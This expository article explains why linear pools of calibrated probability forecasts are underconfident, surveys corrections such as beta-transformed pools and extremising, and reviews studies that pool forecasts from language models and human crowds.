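Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, proved that if calibrated forecasts sometimes differ, any weighted average that gives weight to more than one of them is uncalibrated. It also lacks sharpness, meaning its probabilities are not close enough to 0 and 1. They conclude that a linear pool needs recalibrating even when all its members are calibrated.

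A short calculation shows why. Let Y be 1 when the event happens and 0 when it does not, and take means over many occasions. On the occasions when a calibrated member says pi, Y averages pi, so mean(pi × Y) = mean(pi²). For the pool P, this gives

mean(P × Y) = w1 × mean(p1²) + ... + wn × mean(pn²) = mean(P²) + V,

where V is the average variance of the members' forecasts around the pool. If the pool were calibrated too, mean(P × Y) would equal mean(P²). V would then be 0, and the members would always agree.

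The equation also implies that the frequency of the event rises more steeply than the pool's probability, although the pool is right on average. A straight line fitted to the outcomes against the pool's probability has a slope of 1 + V/var(P), where var(P) is the variance of the pool's probability across occasions. With the coins, V and var(P) are both 0.02, so the slope is 2. Doubling the pool's distance from 0.5 turns 0.7 into 0.9 and 0.3 into 0.1, which are the correct probabilities.

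V, which measures the members' disagreement, is also the amount by which the pool's Brier score is better than the members' average score. So when the members are calibrated, their disagreement makes the pool more accurate than they are on average, but also underconfident.

### Forecasts of quantities

Gneiting and Ranjan (2013), in *Combining predictive distributions*, extended the result to forecasts of quantities such as temperature. They call such a forecast calibrated if the outcome is equally likely to fall at any percentile of the forecast distribution. Stephen Hora showed in 2004 that a mixture of two different calibrated densities is never calibrated. Gneiting and Ranjan's theorem covers any number of forecasts and shows that the pool is always too spread out.

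The proof uses the fact that an outcome's percentile in a linear pool is the weighted average of its percentiles in the individual forecasts. For example, an outcome at the 90th percentile of one forecast and the 40th percentile of another is at the 65th percentile of their equally weighted pool. If a forecast is calibrated, the outcome's percentile in it, written as a number from 0 to 1, has a variance of 1/12. A weighted average of several such percentiles has a smaller variance unless they always coincide, so outcomes land in the tails of the pool less often than they should.

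A linear pool of calibrated forecasts can be much too wide. Suppose a quantity is the sum of two independent parts, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Two forecasters each see a different part, so someone who saw both would know the quantity exactly. Each forecaster predicts a normal distribution centred on the part she has seen, with variance 1, and both are calibrated. The outcome's percentiles in the two forecasts are independent, so the central 80% interval of their equally weighted pool contains the outcome 96% of the time.

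By this measure, a linear pool is at least as spread out as its least spread-out member, so if every member is underconfident, no choice of weights can correct the pool. *Trimmed Opinion Pools and the Crowd's Calibration Problem* (2014) describes how the pool tends towards underconfidence as the members' means move further apart.

### Correcting the pool

Ranjan and Gneiting's remedy is to average first and then recalibrate. Their beta-transformed pool passes the average through the cumulative distribution function of a beta distribution, whose two parameters they fit to past forecasts. If both parameters are 1, the average is unchanged. If both are 5, 0.7 becomes 0.90, 0.5 stays the same and 0.3 becomes 0.10, which is almost exactly the correction needed in the coin example.

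For densities, a simpler option is the spread-adjusted pool, which narrows each member's curve around its median by a common factor before averaging. Another is exterior trimming, which discards the forecasts with the highest and lowest means. *Efficient pooling of predictions via kernel embeddings* (2024) studies pools in which a member's weight varies between ranges of outcomes, so that one fitting step both combines and recalibrates the forecasts.

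Extremising means pushing a pooled probability away from 0.5. A common method raises the pooled odds to a power greater than 1. For example, a power of about 2.6 turns odds of 7 to 3 into 9 to 1. Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, recount two reasons for extremising that Jonathan Baron and co-authors gave in 2014. One is that forecasters hold partly separate information, as in the coin example. The other is that probabilities can't go below 0 or above 1. When the right answer is 0.98, a forecaster can be far too low but at most 0.02 too high, so errors tend to pull the average towards the middle.

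The right amount of extremising depends on how much the members' information overlaps. If both forecasters had watched the same coin, their shared forecast of 0.7 would be correct. Moving forecasts of 0.7 to 0.9 and forecasts of 0.3 to 0.1 would worsen their Brier score from 0.21 to 0.25, no better than always forecasting 0.5. A group therefore needs either past forecasts to estimate the correction or good reason to think that its members know different things.

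Recalibration also loses some of the attractive properties of averaging. It deliberately overrides unanimous opinions, and it can make probabilities inconsistent. If a pool gives three worlds probabilities of 0.7, 0.15 and 0.15, the beta curve above turns these into 0.901, 0.006 and 0.006, which add up to about 0.91. Rescaling them to add up to 1 would make each world's probability depend on how the group had divided up the others. This problem does not arise for a quantity such as temperature, because its outcomes have a natural order and the curve can transform the cumulative probabilities.

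Other kinds of average generally need a correction too. Gneiting and Ranjan prove that when ideal forecasts differ, a large class of averages of continuous distributions, with positive weights that sum to at most 1, can never give the correct distribution conditional on those forecasts. Larger weights can work for yes/no events. In one of their models, an event's probability depends on the sum of two independent normal variables, and each forecaster sees one. The exact rule applies the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function to each forecast, adds the results with weights above 1, and transforms the sum back into a probability. When both variables have variance 1, each weight is √2, and two forecasts of 0.7 combine into 0.93.

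### Temperatures and share prices

Gneiting and Ranjan tested the corrections on one simulation and two sets of real data. In the simulation, three forecasters shared one piece of information and each had another of their own. The second test used two-day-ahead forecasts of the daily high temperature at Seattle-Tacoma Airport, from eight runs of one regional weather model, each with different starting data. It used 500 days for fitting the rules and 559 for testing them. The third test combined two statistical models of daily returns on the S&P 500 share index, with more than 4,000 days for fitting and more than 4,000 for testing. The table gives average log scores on the test data. Each score is the logarithm of the forecast density at the outcome, so it can be positive, and higher is better.

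| | Simulation | Temperature | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single forecast | −1.992 | −2.041 | 3.458 |
| Linear pool | −1.922 | −2.010 | 3.469 |
| Spread-adjusted pool | −1.892 | −1.961 | 3.470 |
| Beta-transformed pool | −1.886 | −1.960 | 3.470 |

In all three cases the linear pool beat the best single forecast, even though it was too spread out. Correcting the spread helped noticeably with temperature, where the best factor narrowed each curve to 77% of its width. The corrected pool's density at the actual temperature was typically about 5% higher than the plain pool's. The correction made almost no difference with share prices, where one model had about four fifths of the weight and the linear pool's spread was already nearly right.

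None of the corrections recovers all the members' information. In the simulation, someone with all the forecasters' information could expect a log score of about −1.42. A Bayesian who saw only the three forecasts, but knew how the simulation produced them, could expect about −1.78. Both are well above the best pool's −1.886. For share prices, Gneiting and Ranjan built a single model with the features of both components, and it scored 3.473, slightly better than any pool. Combining members' information directly, when possible, is better than pooling their forecasts.

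### Pairs of language models

Peng and colleagues tested whether two weaker language models could together match a stronger one. They used ForecastBench, which collects questions about future events and scores the forecasts once the outcomes are known. They sorted 70 language-model forecasters into 16 overlapping groups, each with at least 1,000 yes/no questions that every model in the group had answered. In each group, the benchmark was the model with the best Brier score, and they formed every pair of the weaker models, which gave 1,121 pairs.

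The study compared plain averages of probabilities and of log odds with versions that used a coefficient for each model, fitted on half of the questions. For a yes/no question, the plain log-odds average is the equally weighted geometric pool. The table shows how often each rule succeeded on the other half of the questions.

| Rule | Matched or beat the stronger model | Came within 5% of its score | At least as good as both members |
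|---|---|---|---|
| Learned linear | 28.1% | 65.1% | 95.7% |
| Learned log-odds | 7.5% | 41.7% | 91.2% |
| Plain average | 6.2% | 30.8% | 65.7% |
| Plain log-odds average | 4.6% | 33.5% | 61.5% |

The plain average of probabilities and the plain average of log odds performed about equally well. The average of probabilities matched the stronger model in 70 pairs and the average of log odds in 52, but the latter came within 5% of the stronger model more often. Learning made a much bigger difference than the choice of rule, especially for linear pooling. Learned linear pooling had a better Brier score than the plain average of probabilities in 85% of pairs. It also matched or beat the stronger model's calibration in 69% of pairs, compared with 24% for the plain average.

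The winning rule is not linear pooling in the sense of the earlier theorems, because its coefficients need not sum to 1. For the best pair in each group, the sums range from 0.66 to 1.06. In one group, the rule multiplies Claude 3.5 Sonnet's probability by 0.532 and GPT-4o's by 0.133, then adds the results. If both models give an outcome a probability of 0.9, the rule gives it 0.60, which violates unanimity. Both models would then give the opposite outcome 0.1 and the rule would give it 0.07, so the rule's probabilities for the two outcomes would sum to only 0.66.

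Shrinking every probability like this makes sense for forecasters who say yes too readily. In *Wisdom of the silicon crowd* (2024), Schoenegger and colleagues found this bias in twelve language models, whose average forecast was significantly above 50% although almost as many questions resolved no as yes. A linear rule whose coefficients sum to 0.66 corrects the bias by turning two forecasts of 0.5 into 0.33. The learned log-odds rule cannot do this because it has no constant term, so two forecasts of 0.5 always give 0.5.

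The gap between 28.1% and 7.5% is weak evidence that averaging probabilities is better than averaging log odds, because much of it may come from the linear rule's ability to lower every forecast. In all five groups where Peng and colleagues saw the clearest gains from pairing, the best linear pair's coefficients sum to less than 0.8. A fairer test would let both rules correct a general bias towards yes.

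Correcting bias does not seem to explain the whole gain. As a control, Peng and colleagues recalibrated each weaker model separately, with a fitted slope and constant on the log-odds scale. The best recalibrated model matched the benchmark in 7 of the 16 groups and the best learned linear pair in only two, while the best learned pair matched the benchmark in 11. This comparison favored the pairs, because each group has many more pairs than single models to choose from. The benchmark was also the stronger model without recalibration, and recalibrating it would have made it harder to beat.

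Peng and colleagues used the test scores to choose both the benchmark and the eligible pairs, which affects their two main results differently. The best test score probably reflects a little luck, which makes it harder to match and may lower the 28.1% figure. By contrast, the 11 successful groups include any group in which at least one pair succeeded, and someone choosing a pair in advance would not know which one to pick.

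Adding more models did not reliably help. The number of groups with a successful learned linear pool rose from 11 with two models to 12 with three, but was 11 again with four or five. Learned linear pooling did especially well on finance questions, where the benchmarks' Brier scores ranged from 0.210 to 0.247. Always forecasting 0.5 gives a score of 0.25, so these benchmarks were not hard to match. The benchmarks were more accurate on politics, with scores between 0.075 and 0.111.

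### Learning from old questions

The random split gave the learned rules another advantage, because the two halves came from the same period and could include parts of the same compound question. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, set a harder test by splitting the questions by date. He asked 15 language models for probabilities on 254 yes/no questions from Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money. He trained the learned rules on the 160 questions that resolved before September 2025 and tested them on the 94 that resolved later, after every model's training data ended.

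Douven compared four fixed rules (the arithmetic, harmonic and log-odds averages and the median) with two learned rules (a small neural network and a logistic regression). Both learned rules had better Brier scores than every individual model and every fixed rule. The regression did about as well as the network, which suggests that most of the benefit comes from weighting the models appropriately rather than from complicated interactions between them.

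The regression that Douven calls a linear combination multiplies each probability by a coefficient, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability with an S-shaped curve, so it is not a linear pool. It can therefore correct the models' confidence as well as weight the models. Like the results of Peng and colleagues, Douven's results support fitting a rule to past data but do not show that the arithmetic average is the best rule to fit.

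The study also shows that old questions can make a model look like a better forecaster than it is, because it may have seen some of the answers in training. On the full set of questions, the large commercial models seemed to be 35.8% better than the small ones, but on the later questions the gap was 8.9%. Anyone who sets weights by past performance could therefore give too much weight to a model that remembers answers. Douven's learned rules did well despite this problem. But the language models were still substantially less accurate than the market's human traders, even when he used the market's probability from the date each model's training data ended.

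### Crowds of people and models of epidemics

Simple rules can work well for combining forecasts from different kinds of forecasters, such as people and language models. In the main study of *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, Schoenegger and colleagues compared the median forecast of twelve language models with the forecasts of 925 people in a three-month tournament and found no statistically significant difference. But the test used only 31 questions, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference. In a second study, they showed GPT-4 and Claude 2 the median human forecast and let the models revise their own. This made the models between 17% and 28% more accurate. Averaging the human and machine forecasts did better still, so the models evidently used the human forecast less effectively than a simple average did.

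Douven cautions against expecting too much from crowds. He cites recent analyses of professional forecasts in which the mean or median was often only modestly better than a forecaster chosen at random. By the Brier identity, the average's advantage equals the variance of the forecasts, so averaging adds little when professionals read the same news and use similar methods.

Epidemic forecasters have to decide how wide a combined forecast should be. Dropping the outermost values, as the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub did, and quantile averaging both give a narrower forecast than the plain linear pool. If every model is calibrated, the theorem supports some narrowing. In the example of the sum of two parts, the linear pool's 80% range contains the outcome 96% of the time. Quantile averaging lowers this to 93%, which is still too wide. But if the models are overconfident, narrowing can make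 the combined forecast too narrow.

### When a plain average holds up

Plain averaging works best when the members are overconfident. Suppose the two forecasters, who each see one coin, overreact by saying 0.9 after heads and 0.1 after tails. Each then has a Brier score of 0.25, the same as always saying 0.5. But their average gives the correct probabilities, which are 0.9 after two heads, 0.5 after one and 0.1 after none. Their overconfidence cancels the underconfidence that averaging introduces, so extremising would make the average less accurate.

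The cancellation is rarely so exact, but it helps explain why the linear pool succeeds in practice despite the theorem. Gneiting and Ranjan note that real forecast distributions are often too narrow. They also recommend the plain pool when there are few past forecasts to learn from, because an estimated correction can then add more error than it removes. They expect a corrected pool to do better when there is plenty of data and the members are well calibrated. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* criticises the common practice of publishing the mean of financial analysts' predictions, because the mean is not always the most informed forecast those predictions support.

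Plain averaging is also safe when members share nearly all their information, since extremising then has little benefit. But it cannot remove an error that they all make. This is a particular concern with repeated answers from a single language model, which *Consensus is Not Verification* (2026) calls an inner crowd, as opposed to an outer crowd of different models. If a model has learned something false, averaging a hundred of its answers will mostly reproduce the mistake. Different models can share mistakes too if they have learned from similar text.
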